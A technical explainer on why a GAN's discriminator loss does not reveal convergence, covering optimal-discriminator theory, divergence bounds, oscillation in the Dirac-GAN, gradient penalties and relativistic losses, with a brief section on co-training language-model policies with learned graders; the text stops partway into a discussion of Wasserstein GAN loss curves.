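# Why discriminator loss does not show that a GAN has converged, and what this means for policies trained against learned graders

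## What adversarial training is and what convergence would mean

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce new examples that resemble a given dataset, such as photographs of faces or images of handwritten digits. It consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into samples. The discriminator receives both real examples and the generator's samples, and outputs the probability that each one is real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, with competition improving both until the forged notes pass for genuine.

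For most neural networks, the loss curve is a good guide to whether training is working and when to stop. Training a GAN produces two loss curves, one for each network, and they mostly don't show this because of how the two losses are defined.

### The game and its losses

Let $p$ be the distribution of the real data and $q$ the distribution of the generator's samples. The generator $G$ takes a vector $z$ of random noise, usually Gaussian or uniform, and outputs a sample $G(z)$. Nobody writes $q$ down as a formula; it is whatever distribution the outputs happen to have. The discriminator $D$ takes an example $x$ and outputs a number $D(x)$ between 0 and 1. Its loss, in natural logarithms, is

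$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\ln D(x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\ln(1 - D(x))].$$

This is the standard cross-entropy loss of a two-class classifier, with the label 1 for real examples and 0 for generated ones. A discriminator that gives 0.9 to every real example and 0.1 to every generated one has a loss of 0.21. One that gives 0.5 to every example has a loss of $2\ln 2$, or 1.386. One that gives 0.4 to every real example and 0.6 to every generated one does even worse, with a loss of 1.83.

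Training alternates between the two networks. In the procedure of Goodfellow and colleagues, each round starts with the discriminator. The algorithm draws a small batch of real examples and an equally large batch of generated ones, then takes one gradient step on the discriminator's parameters to lower $L$. It does this $k$ times. Next, it draws fresh noise, passes it through the generator and then the discriminator, and takes one step on the generator's parameters while keeping the discriminator's fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues used $k = 1$, which requires the least computation. They explained that training the discriminator to its optimum in every round would take far too much computation and, on a finite dataset, would cause overfitting.

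Training schedules have varied since. In the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), Goodfellow recommended simultaneous updates, one step for each network. In *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017), Fedus, Rosca and colleagues made five discriminator updates for every generator update in their experiments on synthetic data. Google's online course page *GAN Training* describes longer phases, in which one network trains for one or more epochs (full passes through the data) while the other stays fixed. Under all of these schedules, the generator normally faces a discriminator that is only partly trained against it.

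The generator's loss comes in two versions. In the minimax version the generator's objective is the exact opposite of the discriminator's:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\ln D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\ln(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The expression is $-L$. Only its second term depends on the generator, so the generator minimises the mean of $\ln(1 - D(G(z)))$. The game is zero-sum (whatever one player gains, the other loses), which makes it convenient for proofs.

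Minimising the mean of $\ln(1 - D(G(z)))$ gives the generator a weak training signal early on, when its samples are poor and most need correcting. Suppose the discriminator computes a raw score $s$ and converts it into a probability, $D = \sigma(s)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The derivative of $\ln(1 - \sigma(s))$ with respect to $s$ is $-D$. Early in training, the discriminator may give a generated image a probability of 0.01, and the derivative then has size 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested the *non-saturating* loss, in which the generator minimises the mean of $-\ln D(G(z))$. Its derivative with respect to $s$ is $-(1 - D)$, which has size 0.99 for the same image. Both losses push the score in the same direction, and according to Goodfellow and colleagues both lead to the same fixed point.

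Practitioners use the non-saturating version almost by default. Fedus and colleagues found it in published code, including the code for the 2014 paper. They complained that later authors wrote of the "standard GAN" without saying which loss they meant, so that criticisms of the minimax game were applied to a method that hardly anyone ran. The choice of loss also affects how to read a training log. With the minimax loss, the generator's curve mirrors the part of $L$ that comes from generated samples. With the non-saturating loss, the two losses no longer sum to a constant, so no single value describes the game, and the generator's curve is a separate quantity.

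Authors also scale the discriminator's loss differently. Fedus and colleagues used $L$ as written above. Goodfellow's tutorial puts a factor of one half before each term, which turns 1.386 into 0.693. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, used the same halves and reversed the sign, and their quantity is the game value

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\ln D(x)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\ln(1 - D(x))] = -\frac{L}{2}.$$

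The discriminator's updates raise $M$, and the minimax generator's updates lower it. Below, $L$ means the full-weight discriminator loss and $M$ this game value.

### Why the loss is unlike a test loss

In ordinary training of an image classifier, the test set is fixed, so the test loss depends only on the classifier's parameters. If the loss falls from 0.9 at step 1,000 to 0.4 at step 50,000, the classifier has become better on that test set. The two losses are comparable even if the test set represents real-world images poorly.

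$L$ depends on the parameters of both networks. Half of the discriminator's inputs are the generator's current samples, which change with every generator update. Suppose $L$ falls from 1.2 to 0.8. The discriminator may have learned to detect a new flaw in the samples, or the generator may have got worse, making its samples easier to spot. Both networks may also have improved, with the discriminator improving faster. A loss of 0.8 is compatible with all three explanations, and they call for different responses.

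The generator's loss is further still from a measure of quality. As Goodfellow pointed out in the tutorial, its formula contains no reference to the training data at all, and everything the generator learns about the data reaches it through the discriminator. A falling generator loss means that the current discriminator gives the samples higher probabilities, which can happen because the samples have improved or because the discriminator has deteriorated. Grnarova and colleagues called the two curves "largely uninformative" for this reason, since each player can undo the other's progress. (Their remedy, the duality gap, replaces the current opponent with the strongest one that can be found.)

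The tutorial also distinguishes optimisation problems from games by their solutions. An optimisation problem is solved at a minimum, a point from which no small step lowers the cost, while a game is solved at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can lower its own cost by changing alone. Descending a cost is a reasonable way to look for a minimum, but it is much less dependable for finding an equilibrium because a step that lowers one player's cost may raise the other's.

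### The best discriminator and the values at equilibrium

For a generator held fixed, one can work out the best possible discriminator by hand. Written as an integral, the loss is

$$L = -\int \big[\,p(x)\ln D(x) + q(x)\ln(1 - D(x))\,\big]\,dx.$$

Assume that $D$ can take any value at any point, independently of its values elsewhere. The integral is then smallest when the bracket is largest at each $x$ separately. Fix an $x$ and write $y$ for $D(x)$. The derivative of $p\ln y + q\ln(1-y)$ is $p/y - q/(1-y)$, which is zero at $y = p/(p+q)$, and since the second derivative is negative this point is a maximum. Hence

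$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}.$$

If some kind of image has a density of 0.03 in the data and 0.01 among the samples, the best discriminator gives it 0.75. The generator's next update then favours such images, which is the right correction because it was producing too few of them. Goodfellow noted in the tutorial that $D^*$ amounts to an estimate of the ratio $p/q$ that the generator can use, which makes the discriminator more like a teacher than an adversary.

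Putting $D^*$ back into the loss gives the value at equilibrium. Since $\frac{p}{p+q}$ is half of $p \big/ \frac{p+q}{2}$, each of the two logarithms contributes a $-\ln 2$, and what remains is twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a distance between distributions that runs from 0 when they are identical to $\ln 2$ when they do not overlap:

$$L(D^*, G) = 2\ln 2 - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p, q), \qquad M(D^*, G) = -\ln 2 + \mathrm{JSD}(p, q).$$

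In the minimax game, the generator does best against such a discriminator by reducing the divergence to zero, which happens only when $q = p$. At that point $D^*$ is $1/2$ everywhere, $L = 1.386$ and $M = -0.693$. Neither player can improve by changing its strategy alone, because any discriminator output other than $1/2$ raises its loss when the two distributions are identical, and the generator gets the same score whatever it produces when the discriminator is constant.

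Ideally, the discriminator loss ends up high, at the value it takes when the discriminator gives every example a probability of 0.5. This makes the curve awkward to read for anyone used to watching losses fall. The page from Google's course describes the same ideal as 50% accuracy, but discriminators with the same accuracy can have different losses. One that answers 0.9 to every example, real or generated, also has 50% accuracy, and its loss is 2.41. MathWorks' documentation page *Monitor GAN Training Progress and Identify Common Failure Modes* gives 0.5 as the ideal score for both networks, but adds that a GAN can succeed without reaching it and advises users to look at the images.

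### Three things people mean by "converged"

Someone who reports that a GAN has converged may mean that the loss curves have flattened, that the parameters have reached an equilibrium, or that the generated distribution matches the data. A run can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

Flat loss curves are the easiest of the three to observe and the weakest. $L$ stays level when both networks improve at the same pace, even though the samples are getting better. It also stays level when both have stopped learning, whether the samples are good or bad.

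Goodfellow's tutorial defines an equilibrium as a point where the discriminator's parameters are at a local minimum of the discriminator's cost and the generator's parameters are at a local minimum of the generator's cost. This definition does not mention the data distribution, and $q = p$ follows only under the extra assumption that both networks can represent any function. The convergence proof of Goodfellow and colleagues also assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that the updates are small changes to the distribution $q$ itself. They conceded that real training, which changes the parameters of a network of limited size, has no such guarantee and that they were relying on the good performance of these networks. The two networks may also circle an equilibrium without reaching it.

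Unless qualified, "convergence" here means that the generator's distribution $q$ matches the data distribution $p$, which is what the user of a GAN wants. Fedus and colleagues argued that the Jensen-Shannon divergence describes the end point of training well and the route to it poorly, and that a GAN can reach the data distribution along paths on which the divergence does not shrink at every step. The match may also not last. If $q$ equals $p$ at some moment while the discriminator still scores some regions higher than others, the next generator update moves $q$ away again. Google's course describes the related case of a discriminator reduced to guessing, where a generator that goes on training receives "junk feedback" and its quality may collapse. The course concludes that convergence is often a fleeting state for a GAN.

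If the distributions match and the discriminator is the best one possible, then by the theorem the loss is 1.386. People who confuse the three claims above usually reverse this by inferring from a flat loss curve, often one near 1.386, that the samples are as good as the data. That inference requires knowing that the discriminator is close to the best response, which a log of $L$ does not show. A discriminator that outputs $1/2$ for every input has a loss of 1.386 against any generator, including one that outputs pure noise.

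### A second setting with two learners

Two models can also set each other's loss in reinforcement learning, where a model called the *policy* produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the outputs that scored well. Often the reward comes from another learned model, the *grader*. Engineers are *co-training* the two when they update both in the same run, each on data that the other has affected. Goodfellow's tutorial describes a GAN's generator in similar terms, as a strange kind of reinforcement learner whose reward changes as the discriminator learns. In *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the policy is a language model that solves mathematics problems. In each training step it writes several answers to a question, the grader, which is given the correct answer, scores each one, and the policy moves towards the answers that scored above the group's average.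 In the same step the grader trains on pairs of answers, each made up of a policy answer that a rule-based checker has accepted and a wrong version of it written by an assistant language model. The grader's loss falls as it scores the right answer further above the wrong one. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses a single set of parameters as both policy and grader, and trains the grading role on labelled examples together with the policy's recent outputs. The schedule in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) looks most like a GAN's. It updates the policy once, then updates the grader a few times on fresh outputs from the updated policy, each paired with a verdict from a separate verifier.

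## What theory says the discriminator's loss can and cannot show

A loss of 1.386 can come from a discriminator that has learned nothing. A low loss is more informative, as the formula for the best discriminator shows.

### A bound that works in one direction

No discriminator can have a lower loss than the best one, $D^*$, so $L$ is always at least $2\ln 2 - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)$. Rearranging gives

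$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) \;\ge\; \ln 2 - \frac{L}{2}.$$

The right-hand side depends only on the logged loss. When $L = 0.2$, it is 0.593. The divergence cannot exceed 0.693, so this generator is certainly far from the data. When $L = 1.386$, the bound is 0, which holds for any two distributions, and at higher losses it is negative.

One can also write down how loose the bound is. Since $p = (p+q)D^*$ and $q = (p+q)(1-D^*)$, the loss is an average cross-entropy between the outputs of $D^*$ and those of $D$, and

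$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \ln 2 - \frac{L}{2} + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim (p+q)/2}\big[\mathrm{KL}(D^*(x)\,\|\,D(x))\big].$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Here it compares two coin flips, one landing "real" with probability $D^*(x)$ and the other with probability $D(x)$, so the last term measures how far the current discriminator is from the best one. Training logs don't include this term because computing it requires the densities $p$ and $q$, which are unknown.

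A small example makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose the data consist of four kinds of example, or modes, each making up a quarter of the total, and the generator produces only one of them. On that mode the data have probability 0.25 and the generator has probability 1, so the best discriminator outputs $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$. On the other three modes it outputs 1. Its loss is

$$L = -\tfrac14\ln 0.2 - \tfrac34\ln 1 - \ln 0.8 = 0.626,$$

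and the JSD is $0.693 - 0.313 = 0.380$. If the generator spreads its samples equally over more of the modes, the best discriminator's loss rises towards 1.386:

| Modes produced | Output of $D^*$ on those modes | Loss of $D^*$ | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.626 | 0.380 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.955 | 0.216 |
| 3 | 0.429 | 1.195 | 0.096 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 1.386 | 0 |

With the best discriminator, the loss ranks these four generators correctly. If the discriminator is instead stuck at 1/2, the one-mode generator has a loss of 1.386, the same as a perfect generator, although its JSD is still 0.380. A discriminator that has learned a little is more worrying in practice. If it outputs 0.45 on the generator's mode and 0.55 on the other three, the loss is 1.246. That is higher than the 1.195 of the three-mode generator with the best discriminator, so anyone comparing the two losses would prefer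 the generator that misses three quarters of the data.

The bound also applies to averages over the true distributions, whereas a discriminator trains on a finite set of real examples. Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, pointed out that a finite set of real examples and a finite set of generated ones have, with probability 1, no example in common, even when the two distributions are identical. This holds for continuous distributions, where an exact repeat has probability zero. A flexible enough discriminator can then memorise which examples are real and which are generated, bringing its loss on them to zero. Putting that zero into the bound would give a JSD of at least 0.693 even if the generator were perfect. Thanh-Tung and colleagues concluded that the value reached by such a discriminator "does not reflect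 the learning progress".

The usual remedy in machine learning is to compute the loss on real examples that the discriminator has never trained on and on fresh samples from the generator. A low loss on these held-out examples does prove, up to sampling error, that the generator is far from the data.

### Perfect discriminators for thin distributions

Training a GAN's discriminator to its optimum may not give a divergence that reflects sample quality, even though the loss of an optimal discriminator ranks the generators correctly in the four-mode table. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) tried something close to this in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. They trained a convolutional GAN for 1, 10 and 25 epochs, froze the generator each time, and trained a new discriminator from scratch against it. In all three cases the discriminator's loss fell quickly towards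 zero and its accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations. A loss of zero corresponds to a JSD of $\ln 2$, the value for distributions that do not overlap at all, even though the samples after 25 epochs were "remarkably good".

Arjovsky and Bottou's explanation is geometric. The support of a distribution is the region where its probability lies. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers, and almost every such list looks like static, so the support of a distribution of photographs is only a very thin part of the space. The support of a generator's outputs is also thin. If its noise vector has 100 entries, the outputs form a surface of at most 100 dimensions, which has zero volume in a space of 12,288 dimensions. Arjovsky and Bottou proved this for networks made of affine layers and the common nonlinearities, such as rectifiers and sigmoids.

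Their Theorem 2.1 covers two distributions whose supports lie in disjoint compact (closed and bounded) sets. Two such sets are some positive distance $\delta$ apart. They still do not touch if each is thickened by $\delta/3$, so there is a smooth function that equals 1 on the thickened set containing the data and 0 on the one containing the samples. This function is a perfect discriminator, and its gradient is zero at every real and generated point because it is constant around each one.

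Theorem 2.2 does not require the supports to be disjoint. It assumes that each support lies in a closed, lower-dimensional surface, that neither distribution gives positive probability to a measure-zero part of its own surface, and that the two surfaces do not "perfectly align". Two lines on a sheet of paper meet the last condition if they cross at a point, but not if they overlap for a stretch. The crossing point has probability zero under both distributions, so a discriminator can be right everywhere else. By Theorem 2.3, the same assumptions make the JSD exactly $\ln 2$ and the KL divergence infinite in both directions, however close the surfaces are.

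Theorem 2.4 bounds the generator's gradient when the discriminator is within $\varepsilon$ of the perfect one in both output and slope. If the generator's samples move at a root-mean-square rate of at most $M$ when its parameters change, the gradient of the minimax loss has size at most $M\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. By the chain rule, the gradient is the discriminator's slope at the sample, times the rate at which the sample moves, divided by $1 - D$. A perfect discriminator has slope 0 and output 0 on generated samples, so the approximate one has a slope of at most $\varepsilon$ there, and $1 - D$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is about $0.0101M$. In the runs with frozen generators, the gradient's size shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator steps.

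While the assumptions hold, an optimal discriminator's loss is zero whether the generator is poor or good, so it does not measure progress. If a training run logs a loss of 0.9, the discriminator is not optimal, and the loss depends partly on how far from optimal it is.

Arjovsky and Bottou argued that the theorems' assumptions are safe to make, because an arbitrarily small random shift of two thin surfaces destroys any perfect alignment with probability 1. This is a good argument for surfaces picked at random, but training is meant to pull the generator's surface onto that of the data. At $q = p$ the surfaces coincide and the JSD is 0, so the theorems describe the approach to $q = p$ but not that point itself. The falling loss in the experiment also has a second possible explanation, since a discriminator that memorises its real examples would produce the same result. Testing on held-out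 examples would separate the two explanations.

For the non-saturating loss, Arjovsky and Bottou found a different quantity behind the gradient. If $p$ and $q$ have densities and the discriminator is optimal, one generator step descends

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,q).$$

The second term has the wrong sign, so it pushes the distributions apart. The first term penalizes missing modes only lightly. In the four-mode example, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is only $\ln 4$, whereas $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$, which corresponds to maximum-likelihood training, is infinite. They took this as an explanation of why GANs produce convincing samples but drop modes. The result assumes that the distributions have densities, while the thin-support theorems cover distributions that do not, so the two do not apply to the same situation. For thin supports, they proved that small random errors in the discriminator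 give the non-saturating update infinite variance. That proof treats the errors in the discriminator's output and in its slope as independent, an assumption they admitted was too strong.

Adding noise to both the real and the generated examples spreads the distributions out and makes them overlap. Arjovsky and Bottou derived a guarantee from this. If the noise has total variance $V$ and a ball of diameter $C$ contains both noisy distributions, then

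$$W(p,q) \;\le\; 2\sqrt{V} + 2C\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{noisy}}, q_{\text{noisy}})},$$

where $W$ is the earth-mover distance, the least total work (probability mass times distance) needed to turn one distribution into the other. This looks like the certificate of quality that the loss otherwise fails to provide, but using it requires knowing that the noisy JSD is small. A discriminator's loss bounds the JSD from below, and the certificate needs a bound from above. Only a discriminator known to be close to optimal would supply one.

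### Two parallel lines

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates the geometry with an example that can be checked by hand. The real data are points $(0, z)$ in the plane, with $z$ uniform between 0 and 1, so they form a vertical line segment. The generator has one parameter $\theta$ and outputs $(\theta, z)$, a parallel segment shifted sideways by $\theta$, so it matches the data distribution exactly when $\theta = 0$.

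For any other $\theta$ the segments do not touch, so the JSD is $\ln 2$ and the best discriminator has a loss of 0, whether the offset is 1 or 0.001. At an offset of exactly zero, the JSD drops to 0 and the best loss jumps to 1.386. The best loss is flat everywhere else, so it has no slope for the generator to follow. But the earth-mover distance is $|\theta|$, because the most efficient way to turn one segment into the other is to slide every point across the gap. This distance falls steadily as the generator improves.

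When the segments are offset by 0.01, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both lowers the JSD from 0.693 to about 0.001, as the theory predicts.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that if the generator's output varies continuously with its parameters, so does the earth-mover distance between its distribution and the data distribution. Under a mild smoothness condition, this distance is also differentiable almost everywhere. Neither result holds in general for the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the KL divergences.

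They used this to replace the discriminator with a critic, which outputs an unbounded score and whose slope is limited. When the limit is 1, the largest achievable gap between the critic's mean score on real data and its mean score on samples equals the earth-mover distance. For the parallel lines with $\theta > 0$, the critic $f(x, y) = -x$ achieves this gap, with a mean of 0 on the data and $-\theta$ on the samples. The critic's loss is therefore a more promising gauge than the discriminator's, but a critic short of its optimum again gives only a lower bound. Arjovsky and colleagues also limited the slope by clamping every weight to a small interval, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. Clamping keeps the slope below some unknown constant $K$, so the critic estimates the distance only up to an unknown scale factor, and one cannot compare its loss between architectures.

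The parallel lines example concerns optimal discriminators and does not prove that an ordinary GAN fails on the task. Fedus and colleagues later trained a non-saturating GAN on it successfully.

### Circling an equilibrium

The analysis so far assumes a fixed generator. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, studied what happens when the generator and discriminator both change, using a GAN with one parameter per player that they named the Dirac-GAN. Unlike some GANs, the Dirac-GAN has an equilibrium, but training still fails to reach it.

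All the real data sit at the point 0. The generator outputs the same number $\theta$ every time. The discriminator gives an input $x$ the raw score $\psi x$, and in the sign convention of Mescheder and colleagues a positive score marks the input as generated. The real point always scores 0, so the discriminator is always undecided about it, and this contributes $\ln 2$ to the loss. In full,

$$L = \ln 2 + \ln\!\big(1 + e^{-\theta\psi}\big).$$

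The only equilibrium is $\theta = \psi = 0$, where $L = 1.386$. Mescheder and colleagues noted that a linear discriminator is as powerful as any other function for this problem, in the sense that its best response still yields the JSD up to constants. For every nonzero $\theta$, making the slope $\psi$ steeper can bring the discriminator's loss arbitrarily close to 0.693, so here too the best loss is the same for all nonzero $\theta$.

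Now let both players follow their gradients of the minimax game with infinitely small steps, an idealisation known as gradient flow. Writing $g = 1/(1+e^{\theta\psi})$, which is always positive, the parameters change at the rates

$$\dot\theta = -g\,\psi, \qquad \dot\psi = g\,\theta.$$

The squared distance from the equilibrium is $\theta^2 + \psi^2$, and its rate of change is $2\theta(-g\psi) + 2\psi(g\theta) = 0$. The distance never changes, so the players go round in a circle for ever. Starting from $\theta = 1$ and $\psi = 0$, half a lap looks like this:

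| Generator $\theta$ | Discriminator $\psi$ | Discriminator loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.386 |
| 0.707 | 0.707 | 1.167 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.386 |
| −0.707 | 0.707 | 1.667 |
| −1 | 0 | 1.386 |

The second half of the lap mirrors the first, with the same losses. The loss swings between 1.167 and 1.667 and crosses 1.386 four times per lap. Two of those crossings happen when the generator is farthest from its target. The other two happen when the generator is on target, but the discriminator is then at its steepest and pushes the generator past it. In this toy game, a loss below 1.386 means that the generator is moving towards the data and a loss above it means that the generator is moving away, but neither shows how far away it is. The average loss over a lap is about 1.37, so an engineer who smooths the curve, as most do, would see a nearly flat line close to the ideal value.

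Mescheder and colleagues found that GAN training can fail to converge because nothing flattens the discriminator. When the generator reaches the target, the discriminator's slope no longer lowers its loss, but keeping the slope doesn't raise the loss either. They argued that the same thing happens in large GANs when the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, because the discriminator may keep a slope pointing away from that surface without increasing its loss. This slope can push the generator off the data distribution even if it starts exactly there.

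The circular path assumes infinitely small steps. With simultaneous updates and a learning rate $h$, each step multiplies the squared distance by $1 + h^2g^2$, so the players spiral outwards whatever the learning rate. Near the equilibrium $g$ is 1/2, and with $h = 0.1$ the distance doubles in roughly 550 steps. With alternating updates, Mescheder and colleagues observed stable cycles around the equilibrium. Training the discriminator on a faster schedule did not help. The non-saturating loss converges under gradient flow, but the distance shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{t}$, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as long.

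*Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2021) derives the drift that finite steps add to gradient flow in general. In a zero-sum game with simultaneous updates, this drift acts like an extra term in each player's loss that favours a larger gradient for the opponent. It can make a stable equilibrium unstable, whereas the paper describes the drift in ordinary supervised learning as benign. In one small example with a learning rate of 0.2, simultaneous updates diverged while alternating updates converged to the equilibrium. The paper's equations leave out errors of third order in the step size, so they too describe small learning rates.

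According to Mescheder and colleagues, Nagarajan and Kolter proved in 2017 that an unregularised GAN does converge near an equilibrium if both distributions have densities and some further conditions hold. The Dirac-GAN does not meet the density condition because all its probability sits at single points. Whether image generation is more like the Dirac-GAN or the case Nagarajan and Kolter studied depends on how narrowly real data are concentrated. Mescheder and colleagues argued that data with a density concentrated near a thin surface cause most of the same difficulty, because training near the equilibrium then consists almost entirely of rotation. They did not claim that every unregularised GAN fails, and they identified two kinds of stable equilibrium that might exist for some architectures.

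### Gradient penalties

The circling suggests its own cure, which is to charge the discriminator for having a slope. Mescheder and colleagues added a penalty to the discriminator's loss in one of two forms,

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\|\nabla_x s(x)\|^2\big], \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\|\nabla_x s(x)\|^2\big],$$

where $s$ is the raw score and $\gamma$ sets the strength. $R_1$ penalises the slope at real examples, and $R_2$ penalises it at generated ones. In the Dirac-GAN both reduce to $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$, and the discriminator's rate of change becomes $\dot\psi = g\theta - \gamma\psi$. The squared distance from equilibrium now changes at the rate $-2\gamma\psi^2$, which is negative whenever the discriminator has any slope. The circle becomes an inward spiral.

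To see how fast, one linearises the motion near the equilibrium and looks at its eigenvalues,

$$\lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - \frac14}.$$

The real part of each eigenvalue gives the rate of approach to the equilibrium, and the imaginary part gives the rate of rotation around it. With $\gamma = 0$ the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, so the parameters circle the equilibrium without getting closer. With $\gamma = 0.2$ each lap reduces the distance to about 28% of what it was at the start of that lap. At $\gamma = 1$ the rotation disappears.

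Too strong a penalty can slow the generator while keeping the discriminator's loss near its equilibrium value. With $\gamma = 10$ and the generator starting at $\theta = 1$, the discriminator settles almost at once at a slope of about 0.05. The classification part of its loss is then 1.362, within 2% of the equilibrium value, although the generator has barely moved. The generator needs about 28 units of training time (steps multiplied by learning rate) to halve its distance to the target, roughly twice as long as one full lap takes without a penalty. Heavy regularisation weakens the discriminator, so its loss looks reassuring for the same reason as that of a discriminator stuck at 1/2.

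For general GANs, Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with either penalty converges at a linear rate or faster, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The theorem assumes the following:

- some setting of the generator's parameters reproduces the data distribution exactly, and the equilibrium discriminator is flat around the data;
- the discriminator is expressive enough to detect any small departure from that generator, and the sets of equivalent solutions are smooth near the equilibrium;
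- the loss has a particular curvature at the equilibrium, which the standard GAN loss satisfies;
- the learning rates are small enough, and training starts close enough to the equilibrium.

The last assumption matters most in practice, because the theorem does not give the size of the neighbourhood in which it holds, and an ordinary run starts from random parameters. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledged this, and they left finite batches and generators that cannot match the data exactly to future work. On images, they found that training without a penalty quickly collapsed onto a few modes and that adding $R_1$ made it stable. They checked convergence itself only on two-dimensional problems, where they could estimate the earth-mover distance, because for high-dimensional data "we lack a metric that can reliably detect non-convergent behavior".

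Some other well-known methods fail on the Dirac-GAN, including the Wasserstein GAN when its critic makes a fixed number of updates per generator update. The Wasserstein distance is smooth in the parallel-lines example, but this helps only if the critic stays close to optimal. Near the equilibrium, the optimal critic's slope flips from one extreme to the other as $\theta$ changes sign. Adding noise to the data does make training converge.

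Thanh-Tung and colleagues also objected that $R_1$ and $R_2$ penalise the discriminator's slope only at the examples. A discriminator can therefore be flat at every real and generated point and very steep in between, as it is when it has memorised its training set. They accepted that the penalties guarantee convergence but denied that the penalties make the discriminator generalise. They proposed penalising the slope along paths between generated and real examples.

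### A regularised baseline from 2025

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) extended these results to a *relativistic* loss, which depends on the difference between the discriminator's scores for a generated example and a real one, rather than on each score separately. Huang and colleagues chose this loss to address mode collapse. When one boundary separates all real examples from all generated ones, a generator can satisfy the standard loss by moving every sample just past it, whereas pairing each sample with a real example keeps a boundary near each real example. They relied on Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020), who showed that the standard loss has exponentially many bad local minima and that the relativistic one has none corresponding to dropped modes. Huang and colleagues noted that even when a path to a good solution exists, gradient descent may not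 follow it.

The discriminator's expected loss at equilibrium depends on the loss function. A relativistic discriminator that gives every example the same score has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693, instead of the 1.386 expected with the standard GAN loss. As before, it has this loss against any generator.

Huang and colleagues proved that training with the relativistic loss does not always converge without a penalty, but that with $R_1$ or $R_2$ it converges near an equilibrium. They proved the first result using the Dirac-GAN, where the relativistic loss differs from the standard loss only by a constant, so the generator and discriminator trace the same circles under both. The proof of the second closely follows that of Mescheder and colleagues, including its assumptions, except that the equilibrium discriminator may take any constant value on the data.

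With this loss, they removed the stabilising tricks from the image generator StyleGAN2 and rebuilt it with newer network components. On a dataset of faces at 256 by 256 pixels, the new model had a Fréchet Inception Distance (a measure of image quality for which lower is better) of 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. They did not claim to beat every model, and they had not tested the method on high-resolution ImageNet or on generating images from text. These scores measure the quality of the samples at the end of training and do not establish that the parameters had reached an equilibrium.

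Huang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that bears more directly on the theorem. They trained small networks on Stacked MNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common modes built from handwritten digits, and used a digit classifier to count the modes each generator produced. With $R_1$ alone, training diverged early for both the standard and the relativistic loss, and varying $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 100 did not stabilise the relativistic run. The local theorem covers $R_1$ alone, but it guarantees convergence only near the equilibrium, and these runs started far from it. Huang and colleagues attributed the divergence to the discriminator's slope on generated samples, which exploded because $R_1$ restrains only the slope on real ones.

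With both penalties, training was equally stable for both losses, but the generator trained with the relativistic loss produced all 1,000 modes, while the one trained with the standard loss produced 693.

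## Training runs in which the loss was compared with the samples

The discriminator's loss depends partly on how far the discriminator is from its best response, and the formulas do not show how much this distorts the curve in an ordinary run. To find out, researchers have trained GANs and compared the loss with the samples, or with a distance they could compute exactly.

### A new discriminator against a frozen generator

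In Arjovsky and Bottou's frozen-generator test, every new discriminator became perfect, so no one could have told from the final losses alone which generator made the good images. Because the plotted accuracies were running averages, the discriminators probably became perfect sooner than the curves suggest.

The same experiment shows why engineers do not simply train the discriminator to its optimum and log that loss. As each new discriminator improved, the gradient of the minimax loss shrank. The gradient of the non-saturating loss grew quickly and became noisier, except when the generator had already converged, and updating the generator with it made the samples markedly worse. In a standard GAN, then, training the discriminator to its optimum would give the loss a fixed meaning but harm the generator, so practitioners stop well before that point.

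This evidence comes from a single architecture, the convolutional design known as DCGAN, and Arjovsky and Bottou judged the samples by looking at them.

### The Wasserstein GAN's loss curve

In theory, an optimal critic in a Wasserstein GAN still gives the generator a useful gradient. Arjovsky and colleagues argued that one can and should train the critic as far as possible, and they claimed that their loss was "a meaningful loss metric" that tracks sample quality. As the loss, they plotted the gap between the critic's mean scores on real and generated images, so a lower value should mean better samples.

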